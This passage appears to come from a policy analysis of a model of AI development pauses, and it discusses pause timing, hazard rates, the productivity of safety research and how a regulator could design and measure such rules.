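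This can change if safety research becomes three times as productive on stronger models and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later. The best pause then starts in month nine and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Either condition alone makes almost no difference.

If safety research achieves nothing, some ways of slowing AI development make people less safe. A rule that reserves minimum shares of computing for customers and safety research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making developers use older models for their research raises it by 16.8 points. A year's pause at the start still lowers it by 4.7 points, because the developer has more computing power afterward and passes through the dangerous stages faster. This assumes that a given advance is no more dangerous when it happens faster. A pause that starts after about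 month 13 raises the risk.

These results support acting early in the sense that, once AI can automate software engineering, safety research should usually come before further advances. They do not show that a government should impose such a pause today, before AI has reached that point. The model starts at that milestone and assumes the danger is real, so the regulator cannot learn that the rule was unnecessary. The regulator also commits to a rule at the start, and the only cost is lost services, with no sunk compliance cost. The model therefore cannot measure the option value of waiting.

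A government could combine the two approaches by passing the law now and starting the pause only when AI reaches the milestone. Most of the cost would then stay avoidable until the danger was closer. Passing the law only after the milestone would be risky, because the hazard exceeds Gan's ceiling about 13 months later if development continues at full speed.

Assuming a constant yearly hazard can also be very misleading, because the hazard in the model rises steeply. At full speed, it climbs from about 0.5% a month at the start to a rate of 120% a month at the end, which would make catastrophe within a month about 70% likely. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Even the starting rate, 5.6% a year, is six times the illustration's basic break-even figure of 0.91%. If the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 5% instead of 75%, the hazard starts at only 0.2%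 a year and passes 0.91% a year in about the tenth month.

Gan's required productivity levels do not depend on the 75%, because the ceiling in his model falls in line with the danger. They depend much more on whether early safety knowledge still protects people from later AI models. If half of that knowledge is lost by the end, learning first requires productivity slightly above the fitted value. Gan's model also assumes that regulators can measure the hazard and that developers obey, although safety research is hard to distinguish from work that makes AI models more capable.

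A regulator would therefore gain a great deal from measuring how much safety research reduces danger. If those measurements raised the lowest plausible estimate of the research's productivity from 0.69 of the fitted value to the full fitted value, the cost of keeping both promises would fall by about two-thirds. Researchers can start measuring this on today's models, whether or not the government has adopted a rule.
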